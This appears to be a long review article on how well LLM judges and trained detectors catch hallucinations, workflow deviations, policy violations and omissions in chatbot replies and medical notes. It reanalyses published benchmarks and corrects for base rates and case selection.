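The judge separated good replies from bad about as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. It caught almost the same share of errors and wrongly flagged a slightly smaller share of clean replies. If half the RAGTruth replies had contained errors, its F1 would have been 0.83, the same as on the planted errors. Its F1 was lowest on RAGTruth, but it also beat flagging every reply by the widest margin there.

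On TRIVIA+, the same correction raises F1 from 0.69 to 0.78, so prevalence explains roughly two-thirds of the gap from HaluEval. On Dolly, F1 rises only from 0.65 to 0.68, so prevalence explains very little of the gap. The judge missed a third of the hallucinations in Dolly, compared with about one in seven in RAGTruth.

Planted errors can't explain that difference, because both datasets contain natural answers to MS MARCO questions. Dolly's supplied texts are longer, and Hu and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. Their annotators also labelled answers differently, checking each claim separately after another model had split the answers into claims. Any of these could have lowered recall, and the results don't show which did. For this judge, the difference between these two natural datasets was larger than the difference between planted and natural errors.

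### Why planted errors help a trained detector

The fine-tuned detector's F1 falls much too far for error prevalence to explain. If half the examples in each dataset contained errors, its F1 would be about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+, still far below its 0.996 on HaluEval.

A likely reason is that HaluEval's right answers come from HotpotQA, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones under instructions that allowed them to be about five words longer. A detector trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn to recognise ChatGPT's wording without checking any facts. It is hard to see how else a 7-billion-parameter model could be almost perfect when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 81.5% of the time.

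In the natural datasets, the same models wrote both the good replies and the bad ones, so style is a weaker clue to which replies are bad. It may still help a little, because some models hallucinate more than others. In TRIVIA+, the hallucination rate was 18% for the commercial model and 43% for Mixtral, one of the open models.

Chen and colleagues support this explanation with a map of the replies, made from a language model's numerical representations and fitted on labelled training data. HaluEval's planted errors form a separate cluster, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ mix with the correct replies. The map shows that HaluEval's planted errors differ from its correct replies in a way that can be learned, but it doesn't show that the difference is style.

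An experiment in *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) makes it less likely that the planted answers are simply off topic. Sinha first made easy errors by swapping answers between questions. A detector based mainly on how closely an answer's meaning matched the source caught 96% of them with no false alarms. On HaluEval, the same method had to flag every correct answer to catch about 95% of the planted errors. ChatGPT's wrong answers fit their topics well, so the fine-tuned detector probably learned something other than how to spot off-topic answers.

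Planted errors in HaluEval also take up more of the reply. The whole answer "Labour Party" is wrong, while a natural error may be one detail in a RAGTruth answer, which averages 119 words. This should help an LLM judge as well, yet its balanced accuracy was no higher on HaluEval. Faulty labels may have cancelled the advantage. Chen and colleagues note that a model told to hallucinate may fail to do so, and one of ChatGPT's instructions was to make the answer too general or too specific, which need not make it false. A judge that accepts such an answer is scored as missing a hallucination, while a trained detector can still match the label by recognising that ChatGPT wrote the answer.

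The judge's own leaning also matters. Sinha tested GPT-4o-mini on a small sample from HaluEval and found a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 87% and 24%. Their balanced accuracies are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.82, so the 20-point difference in recall is mostly a difference in how readily they flag. (Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as "real" because ChatGPT wrote them, whereas Chen and colleagues exclude errors written on request from natural hallucinations.)

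### A plain judge against trained detectors

Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging for anyone who has no labelled data. On TRIVIA+, the plain judge had the highest F1 of all the detectors. On RAGTruth, its F1 was five points below the fine-tuned model's, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.83 to 0.81. The comparison favoured the fine-tuned model, because the researchers chose its threshold to maximise F1 on the test data, while the judge had no threshold to tune.

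This reverses an earlier result. When Niu and colleagues introduced RAGTruth, they reported an F1 of 0.46 on the questions for a GPT-4-turbo judge, although its published precision and recall give 0.49. Either score is far below the 0.68 of a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 0.67, so trained detectors had barely changed while the judges had nearly caught up. The judges improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. GPT-4-turbo caught 91% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged about 39% of the clean replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 86% and wrongly flagged 21%.

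Chen and colleagues credit better models and a carefully written prompt, but both changed, so their separate contributions are unknown. The trained detector here was small, and a larger one might regain the lead. Still, an operator could have matched the small detector on natural errors without collecting any labels.

Further changes to the prompt helped little. Adding three examples changed F1 by at most about one point. The optimised prompt made the judge stricter, which raised recall on RAGTruth to 96% but lowered precision to 37%.

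### Long texts

TRIVIA+ is the only one of the four datasets with enough long texts to test the effect of length. Every detector had a lower F1 on texts longer than 5,000 characters than on texts shorter than 1,000, with drops of 0.09 to 0.23. Chen and colleagues call this a sharp degradation.

Their own figures show that hallucinations were also less common with long texts, which lowers F1 by itself.

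| | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hallucinations | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| F1 of plain judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| F1 of fine-tuned detector | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| F1 of SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

The plain judge's F1 fell the least, by 0.09. If its recall and false-positive rate were the same at every length, the change in prevalence alone would lower its F1 by the same amount, from 0.73 to 0.64. The drop is therefore not evidence that long texts made the judge worse.

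The check is rough because the shares of hallucinations are for the whole dataset, while the scores come from a test set of 645 replies. The long and short texts also come from different mixes of question sets, so even a real change in recall might not be due to length.

Prevalence explains less than half of the fine-tuned detector's drop. Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of the TRIVIA+ training examples, which may explain part of the rest. SelfCheckGPT's drop is about three times what prevalence would predict.

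### Choosing cases on which detectors disagree

Scores can also fall because researchers deliberately leave out easy cases. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to spend their annotators' time on difficult summaries. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges, on summaries by ten models, and kept the articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable articles, they had 660 summaries.

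On these summaries, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%, and the best detector, a GPT-4-Turbo judge, had 58%. GPT-4o's macro F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated summaries and the F1 for clean ones, was 0.41. Flagging every summary would give about 0.40.

Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose two detectors are each right on 90% of replies and make independent mistakes. They disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of replies. Exactly one detector is right on each of those, so their average accuracy on disputed replies is 50%, however good they are overall. When five detectors split three to two, their average accuracy is 60% if the majority is right and 40% if it is wrong. Testing only on disputed replies leaves out the unanimous cases, which account for most of a good detector's correct answers.

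This arithmetic does not apply to a detector that played no part in selecting the cases, but such a detector may still do poorly on them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested one such detector, o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model set to reason for longer. With one prompt, its balanced accuracy was 83% on RAGTruth's summaries and 76% to 83% on two other datasets, but 63% on FaithBench. GPT-4o, which had been used to select the cases, fell by a similar amount, from 80–85% to 63%. The low scores therefore reflect difficult summaries as well as the selection arithmetic, although the two OpenAI models may make some of the same mistakes.

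Disputed cases are often hard for people too. FaithBench has a "questionable" label for summaries that could reasonably be judged either way, such as one that rounds a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours". Another label, "benign", covers additions that most readers would accept, such as President Biden's first name. When annotators worked independently, their agreement could be as low as chance, and it improved only after discussion. Tamber and colleagues left both groups out of their main test, which probably partly explains why GPT-4o scored 63% on that test but 56% in the original study.

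Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply only to challenging summaries. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 56% on FaithBench can't be used to estimate how well it would do on ordinary summaries, and detectors may rank in a different order there.

### Human-annotated examples of the same article

Tamber and colleagues also improved detection on FaithBench with a method called FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before it assesses the tenth. With this method, o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without annotations. It caught 81% of the clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean summaries. When the researchers kept the grey-area cases and counted them as hallucinations, balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% without annotations.

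The gain probably comes more from seeing examples about the same article than from seeing examples in general. Chen and colleagues' three general examples hardly changed their judge's scores. Summaries of one article often repeat the same claims, so a judge can use an annotator's note on one summary to decide about a doubtful phrase in another. As Tamber and colleagues gave their judge more annotated summaries, it caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms.

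FaithJudge is useful for comparing new models on articles that people have already annotated. A deployed chatbot constantly gets new questions and documents, for which there are no annotated replies to show the judge.

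## Legal and customer-service chatbots: judges that flag too much

In the mental health study, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost no hallucinations. Detectors for legal and customer-service chatbots often flag too many sentences, because much of what these chatbots write isn't a factual claim. The chatbots ask for details, suggest next steps and offer more help, and a detector that looks for support for these sentences in a document won't find any.

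Researchers have tried telling judges what to ignore and giving them the rules the chatbot should follow. Rules help judges catch more errors but can make them flag far too much. In one test, false alarms rose for all five judges, in one case from 20% to 82% of correct conversations.

### A legal chatbot in India

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a chatbot that helps people in India with consumer complaints, for example against an airline or a bank. For each message, the chatbot retrieves four passages from a collection of legal documents, and a language model writes the reply. Legal experts from the National Law School of India held 115 conversations with the chatbot, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each.

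The definition of hallucination covers any phone number or address that is missing from both the retrieved passages and the user's messages, even if it is correct. It excludes the National Consumer Helpline's number, which the chatbot has to include in its replies, and suggestions such as "you may seek a lawyer".

The researchers compared their own system, HalluDetect, with two existing detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1. The existing detectors are trained classifiers, small models that learned from labelled examples to decide whether a source supports a text. HalluDetect is an LLM judge that uses several prompts:

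1. It retrieves eight passages instead of four, so that it is less likely to flag a claim just because the supporting passage is missing.
2. An LLM summarises the earlier conversation, focusing on what the user said.
3. The LLM lists sentences in the reply that contradict the passages or lack support, with reasons.
4. It removes items covered by a list of exemptions, such as general knowledge and plausible suggestions, and rates the rest from 1 to 5 for severity. Only items rated 4 or 5 remain.
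5. It combines the flags from all turns and removes repeats.

Reviewers marked each flag as right or wrong and listed the hallucinations the detector missed. The last column is calculated from the published precision.

| System | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | Trained classifier | 0.969 | 0.306 | 0.465 | 2.3 |
| HHEM 2.1 | Trained classifier | 0.984 | 0.279 | 0.435 | 2.6 |
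| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | LLM judge | 0.806 | 0.546 | 0.651 | 0.8 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 0.943 | 0.543 | 0.689 | 0.8 |

The classifiers' high recall alone doesn't show that they detect hallucinations well. HHEM's scores are what we would expect if it flagged nearly everything and a little over a quarter of the items were hallucinations. The paper doesn't report how many items were clean, so the false-positive rates are unknown.

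### Why ordinary conversation looks like hallucination

Anaokar and colleagues explain that the two classifiers were built to check single answers to questions. In a conversation, they also flag questions, suggestions and common-sense remarks such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines". When one user complained about a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases and a question about whether he had any evidence.

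LLM judges can make the same mistake. When a user asked about consumer courts in Tripura, HalluDetect's first pass flagged an unsupported address, two phone numbers and the closing line "feel free to ask". The severity rating then removed the closing line and kept the rest. This suggests a judge without the later steps would also flag too much, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't test HalluDetect with individual steps removed, so it's unclear which helped most.

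The comparison also favours HalluDetect because its prompts contain nearly the same exemptions as the reviewers' instructions. A classifier that flags the National Consumer Helpline number is wrong every time under these rules, but it was not given the exemption. Some of HalluDetect's higher precision therefore comes from prompts that closely match the reviewers' labelling rules. This is still useful to an operator, because adding exemptions to a prompt is much easier than retraining a classifier.

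Exemptions can also hide serious errors. HalluDetect's prompt exempts a remedy that is "plausible but not explicitly mentioned in the context" unless it contradicts the documents. An invented legal remedy can be plausible. The reviewers had a similar rule for advice, so they might not have counted such an error as a miss.

HalluDetect's recall may also be too high if the annotators relied on its flags, because they would have been less likely to notice the hallucinations it missed. The paper describes annotators using HalluDetect to find hallucinations in one part, and legal experts labelling the conversations in another. HalluDetect's known misses include a false address for an Air India office in Bangalore. It also wrongly flagged an email address in a draft legal notice, even though the user had given the address earlier in the conversation.

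The researchers then used HalluDetect to compare five versions of the chatbot, with 30 simulated conversations per version. The original version had 0.82 flags per turn, and the best one had 0.42. The number of conversations with any flag fell much less, from 18 to 14. Almost half of HalluDetect's flags were wrong when people checked them, so the comparison is reliable only if false flags are about equally common for both versions.

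Another way to reduce false alarms is to train the judge on them. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hallucination judge at ByteDance. People check the replies it flags, and the wrongly flagged ones become training examples of difficult but acceptable replies. If the judge passes a reply but other LLMs disagree, the researchers discard the reply instead of training on it, so the training could make the judge more lenient. The judge agreed with human labels on 82.6% of 5,000 replies, but the researchers don't report recall or false alarms separately.

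### Replies that break a procedure

A chatbot can also go wrong without stating anything false. Suppose a user wants to book a viewing of a flat, and the chatbot should next ask which one. If it suggests shared housing instead, it is pursuing the wrong goal, even though the suggestion is reasonable. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello et al., 2026) calls this "procedural hallucination", though others might call it a failure to follow instructions.

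They had two copies of Gemma 4, an open Google model, play a user and a service agent. The agent had a workflow, a chart of the steps to follow for each task. The researchers then re-ran each conversation so that it started the same way, but at a chosen point they told the agent to do one of four things:

- follow the workflow for a different task
- skip, repeat or reorder steps
- pursue a different goal, such as collecting feedback
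- keep to the workflow but obey an extra rule, such as confirming every detail

Each conversation has a known first faulty turn because the faulty behaviour was planted at an intended point. Volunteers checked a sample and found the planted behaviour in 91% of the faulty conversations. In 77% of those, they placed its start within one agent turn of the intended point.

The judges had to name the first faulty turn or say there was none. Five open models did this twice, first with only the conversation and then with the workflow as well. The test set has 17,168 faulty conversations and only 1,073 correct ones, so a judge that flagged every conversation would get an F1 of 0.97. The two error rates are much more informative than F1. In the table, each arrow shows the change when the judge also had the workflow, and balanced accuracy is calculated from the published rates.

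| Judge | Faulty conversations flagged | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Average distance from the faulty turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% → 97% | 20% → 82% | 0.76 → 0.58 | 6.5 → 2.6 turns |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 83% → 97% | 30% → 54% | 0.77 → 0.71 | 5.6 → 2.3 |
| Gemma4-31B | 73% → 93% | 10% → 30% | 0.82 → 0.81 | 5.9 → 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 78% → 93% | 12% → 17% | 0.83 → 0.88 | 5.2 → 2.6 |
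| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 94% | 18% → 21% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 4.5 → 1.8 |

The workflow helped every judge find where a conversation went wrong. The improvement was largest when the agent pursued a different goal. In those cases, the judges' average distance from the actual error fell from between 5 and 7 turns to about one. If a judge isn't given the agent's task, such as making a booking, a polite request for feedback looks fine.

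But only Mistral and Llama became better at telling faulty conversations from correct ones. GPT-OSS became much worse, because it flagged nearly everything.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations break the procedure. With the workflow, Llama would catch 47 of them instead of 40 and raise about 26 more false alarms. GPT-OSS would catch 48 instead of 36 but raise about 585 more false alarms.

### Why the workflow caused false alarms

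The prompt may partly explain the false alarms. The version that includes the workflow defines a hallucination as any turn that doesn't match a step reachable from the current one. If a user mentions the day of an appointment before the agent asks, a sensible agent skips that question, but a judge that reads the workflow literally might flag the agent's next turn. Burdisso and colleagues don't analyse the false alarms, so this is only a possible explanation.

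Another experiment in the paper supports the idea that the wording matters. Qwen3.6-35B had raised false alarms on 54% of correct conversations. In this experiment, it received the workflow as numbered steps in plain language and rated how well the agent followed them, from 0 to 100. It rated a randomly chosen correct conversation above a randomly chosen faulty one 96% of the time. Since the model could tell them apart quite well, its false alarms probably had more to do with the first prompt.

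Next, the researchers described a specific deviation to Qwen and asked whether it had occurred. Qwen confirmed 84% of the real deviations and wrongly confirmed only 2% of those described for correct conversations. This question is easier because it tells the judge what to look for. The researchers had also chosen this set-up from 13 candidates for its agreement with human annotators. Still, an operator worried about particular failures could ask about each one directly, though false alarms would add up over many questions.

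Much simpler detectors did better than all five judges. They learned from 1,061 correct conversations which steps usually follow each other, then flagged unusual transitions. Without seeing the workflow, they caught 93–95% of the faulty conversations and raised false alarms on 12–16% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.9. But one model wrote all the conversations, so real ones would probably be less predictable.

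### Finding the rule that applies

A company may have many rules for its agents, and a judge has to work out which one applies to each reply. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 318 simulated conversations with airline, healthcare and insurance contact centres. For each agent turn, the judge had to name the relevant rule and decide whether the agent had broken it.

The researchers started with rules from real companies and used LLMs to write more. To create violations, they changed some rules in the agent's copy but gave the judge the originals. They kept a changed rule only if another LLM judge missed the violation it caused, so the test is deliberately hard. This filter may also have let in some turns wrongly labeled as violations, because a judge also passes turns that contain no violation.

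All figures below are percentages, in the order healthcare / insurance / airline.

| Judge | Compliant turns judged correctly, with the right rule | Violations caught | Conversations with every turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93 / 92 / 92 | 78 / 84 / 81 | 28 / 30 / 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 / 92 / 88 | 95 / 95 / 91 | 57 / 51 / 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 / 86 / 78 | 90 / 89 / 82 | 39 / 29 / 21 |
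| GPT-4o-mini | 51 / 57 / 52 | 15 / 27 / 20 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49 / 49 / 44 | 26 / 32 / 28 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on airline data | 87 / 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 / 89 | 46 / 39 / 51 |

The last column makes the strongest judges look worse than they are, because a conversation counts as wrong if the judge makes a single mistake in it. A judge that is right on 95% of turns would get all ten turns of a conversation right only 60% of the time.

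The first column doesn't translate directly into a false-positive rate either, because naming the wrong rule also counts as an error. Yang and colleagues reviewed 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns, and 119 of them (57%) came from naming the wrong rule. In one, GPT-5 correctly passed a polite goodbye but linked it to the rule about transferring callers to a human. Most of the other 89 seem to be false accusations. This puts GPT-5's false-positive rate between about 3% and 8%, low compared with the rates for the judges in Burdisso and colleagues' test.

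Some of the false positives came from reading far too literally. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a policy "effective today", and the rule required a calendar date. The agent recorded that day's date, but GPT-5 judged the date arbitrary and flagged a violation.

GPT-5 missed violations more often than it flagged violations that hadn't happened. Of the 256 misses that the researchers reviewed, 70% happened because GPT-5 chose the wrong rule. It typically did so because the agent's reply resembled a different step and satisfied that one.

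In other cases, GPT-5 accepted something close to what the rule required. One airline rule required the agent to transfer damage claims for wheelchairs and other mobility aids to "a human agent or claims workflow". The agent started taking the claim itself, and GPT-5 counted this as a claims workflow. The agent's response is labeled a violation, but GPT-5's reading seems defensible.

Yang and colleagues also tested reward models, which developers train to score the quality of replies. One caught at least 89% of violations in every industry but passed no more than 25% of the compliant turns. Another passed about 95% or more of the compliant turns but caught fewer than half of the violations.

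### A small judge trained on one industry

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 examples from the airline data. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for these examples after seeing the correct labels. The model improved greatly in healthcare and insurance too, although it had seen no examples from either. In healthcare, the share of violations it caught rose from 26% to 89%, and its score on compliant turns rose from 49% to 87%. Since both rose, the model had become better at applying the rules, not just more likely to flag turns.

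The fine-tuned model also caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries. In the new industries, however, Gemini 3 Pro judged every turn correctly in a larger share of conversations than the fine-tuned model did, by 11 to 12 percentage points. The researchers' claim that the fine-tuned model "outperforms leading LLMs" is therefore not true of Gemini 3 Pro in those industries.

Healthcare and insurance were new to the fine-tuned Qwen, but the violations in its test data were created the same way as those in its training data. The detector that Chen and colleagues trained on planted errors was nearly perfect on more planted errors of the same kind, while detectors trained on natural errors did much worse. Qwen may likewise have learned what this pipeline's violations look like, and Yang and colleagues didn't test it on mistakes by real contact-centre agents.

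## Omissions in notes of medical consultations

Judges did poorly on omissions in mental health replies, but whether a reply was incomplete was often debatable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reduced this doubt by deleting known facts from medical notes and testing whether judges noticed. The judges read notes of conversations between doctors and patients, not chatbot replies. Programs called AI scribes now listen to many of these conversations and draft the notes for doctors to sign.

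Judges usually scored a note below the intact version when it contained added or altered content, but they did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Two methods that first list the facts in the conversation did better, but they still missed most of the omissions, and their thresholds failed on notes from commercial scribes.

The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods. They also tested the judge that Composo uses in production, which performed close to chance on omissions. They have released the test notes and prompts.

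### Deleting a fact from a note

Public collections pair recorded consultations with notes by clinicians, which might seem to provide an answer key. But when an AI audit compared 98 of these notes with the transcripts, it found discrepancies that could affect the patient's care in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers therefore built their own key in five steps:

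1. A model lists the facts a note should contain, using only the transcript, and further model calls check the list. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed.
2. A model corrects the clinician's note against the list. The result is the clean note.
3. One model finds every place where the clean note states a chosen fact, and a model from another company checks its work.
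4. The researchers delete either every statement of the fact or only the main one.
5. Two models check that the deletion worked, that no other fact went with it and that the note still reads naturally. A third call settles disagreements.

Facts were difficult to delete completely because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the medical notes. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the checks, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the text read as if someone had cut it. The researchers discarded those 55.

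The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a damaged copy. Testing used 495 of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. In 150 of the omission pairs, the damaged copy contains nothing of the omitted fact. In 86, it contains part of the fact, and in 57 it still states the fact elsewhere.

Each omission also has a severity grade. A missing drug allergy is "critical" because it could change what the next clinician does. A missing detail about when a symptom began is usually "supporting", which means the record is weaker but care probably stays the same. The lowest grade, "peripheral", is for details with no clinical consequence. Two models graded each newly built pair using written definitions, and when they disagreed, the lower grade counted. They agreed fairly well on such grades (kappa 0.66). Without the definitions, another pair of models had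 barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18).

This procedure makes it nearly certain that a fact is missing from the note, but a doctor might not consider the note deficient. No clinician outside the team has assessed this for these pairs.

### Comparing two notes and flagging one

The main score, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the note with the omission below its clean copy, plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. The best plain judge scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs, gave both notes the same score in 41%, and scored the clean copy lower in 16%, for a paired discrimination of about 0.63.

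A judge checking a real note has only the note itself, with no error-free copy to compare it with. It either flags the note or doesn't, so the scores that matter in practice are recall and the false-positive rate.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model, which answered without reasoning first. In some designs the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, and in others it also checks that the note is complete. The designs also differ in whether the judge answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10, and in whether the researchers ask it once or combine eight answers.

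| Judge checks | Answer | Calls | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
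| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

None of the eight LLM judges would be much use for detecting omissions in a single note. The two that flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the notes without them.

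All the pairs with added or altered content come from an earlier version of the benchmark, while 185 of the 293 omission pairs are new, which could bias the comparison. The best judge's score falls slightly, from 0.634 on all omissions to 0.610 on the new ones, so the older omissions did not create the gap. The added and altered content could still be unusually easy to spot. On MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with errors that physicians labelled, the same judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.94 on the benchmark's added and altered content. The MEDEC score is still far above the judge's score on omissions, although MEDEC has no transcripts and is a somewhat different task.

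The gap also appeared with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content in two of the designs but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The poor results on single notes were only partly repeated, as one Gemini judge flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of the clean ones. Gemini can't run without some reasoning, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the difference. The claim that a plain judge can't detect omissions in single notes therefore holds for one GPT model with reasoning switched off, not for LLM judges in general.

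Fox and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that one result on the reliability of clinical judges conflicts with their finding that judges are worse at detecting omissions than hallucinations. In the mental health study, judges were about as good at detecting omissions as hallucinations, or better. But those judges had no source to check claims against, which makes hallucinations harder to find.

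### Why a missing fact may be hard to notice

The researchers explain that an omission leaves no text in the note for a judge to check. A judge can compare a suspected wrong dose with the transcript, but when the note leaves out an allergy, there is no statement to look up.

They draw on *AbsenceBench*, in which Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a much simpler task. Fu's team gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The task takes no judgment, and a short program could do it perfectly. Yet the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of only 71%, and 31% on code.

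Finding extra lines was far easier than finding missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, all three models they tried had an F1 of about 99%. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 74% on missing lines.

They suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which language models relate each part of a text to the other parts. A deleted line has no position in the text for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude's average F1 rose from 67% to 83%, and the other two models improved by 17 and 22 points. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker showing where to look would help any reader. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

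Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. However, reviewing messages is a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on the notes in their own study.

DeLucia and colleagues examined incomplete chatbot replies that their LLM judges had passed. In 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the prompt, the judge's explanation did not mention the gap. Adding clinicians' examples made this less common, but more of the explanations then mentioned a gap and dismissed it as minor.

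### Changes to the prompt

Asking the judge about completeness, using a numeric score, and combining eight answers each slightly improved paired discrimination on omissions. Together, they raised it from 0.50 to 0.63. On single notes, asking about completeness increased both correct flags and false alarms, while using a numeric score reduced both.

Adding an instruction to report omissions to the prompt of Composo's production judge did more than that. The judge then flagged 25.6% of the notes with omissions, up from 16.4%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. The original prompt says that "omissions are NOT errors", but deleting this line didn't help. The added instruction is a real improvement, but the judge is still weak, since it catches only a quarter of the notes with omissions and wrongly flags one clean note in eight.

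They also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model read the mistakes, and then rewrites the prompt. The most promising rewrite scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new consultations. Neither difference was distinguishable from noise.

GEPA tested every prompt with reasoning switched off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). One of its prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript before checking the note, which was hard to do under those limits. When the judge had room to reason, that prompt was one of the two methods that worked.

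### Listing the facts first

The other method is a pipeline of several model calls. The first extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. The second removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest for severity. The third classifies each fact as fully, partly or not at all present in the note. If a fact seems absent, a fourth call checks again and must quote the note to overturn that result. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

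In one of the researchers' examples, the patient has a positive Murphy's sign, which means it hurts to breathe in while the doctor presses below the right ribs. This suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The clean note records the finding twice, under the examination and in the doctor's impression. The researchers removed both mentions from one copy of the note and only the mention under the examination from another.

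The plain judge passed all three notes. The pipeline flagged the copy with both mentions of the finding removed and identified what was missing. A physician who didn't know which output came from which judge agreed that the finding was missing. Neither method flagged the copy that still had the finding in the impression.

The final rule matters as much as the checks. On the held-out consultations, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes that contained too small a share of the facts caught 7.6%. Each rule produced one false alarm. One missing fact out of 38 hardly changes this share, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission.

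GEPA's prompt makes the same kind of check in one call. With reasoning switched on, it gave nearly every clean note a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. These are the results on the full test set, using a majority of three runs for the GEPA prompt:

| Method | Paired, omissions | Paired, added or altered | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
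| Best plain judge | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GEPA prompt with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The GEPA prompt cost about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents. The pipeline's flags are more useful to a doctor because they identify the missing fact. However, the pipeline is poor at spotting invented content, because adding it doesn't reduce the number of transcript facts in the note. An operator would need a second judge for that.

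Both methods did better on critical omissions, of which the pipeline caught 40% and the GEPA prompt 59%. In 57 notes, the fact removed from one place was still stated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the GEPA prompt flagged 4. This may be partly because the GEPA prompt tells the judge not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once, and the checking prompt in a simpler version of the pipeline accepts a fact in any section. Without these 57 notes, the pipeline would have caught 31% of the omissions and the GEPA prompt 44%.

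### What produces the improvement

The researchers credit the improvement to replacing one open question, whether anything is missing, with many checks for particular facts. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the pipeline than for the GEPA prompt.

On 131 held-out omission pairs, giving the plain judge the pipeline's list of facts raised its paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. Also giving it room to reason raised the score to 0.70. The simpler pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on every fact and did no reasoning at that stage, reached 0.79. Separate verdicts therefore seem to matter more than the list or extra reasoning, although some of these figures come from a single run.

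Reasoning alone could explain much of the GEPA prompt's gain, because the plain judge matched its score of 0.67 on these pairs once it could reason. The researchers didn't test whether the plain judge with reasoning would give clean notes a 10, which would allow an equally simple rule.

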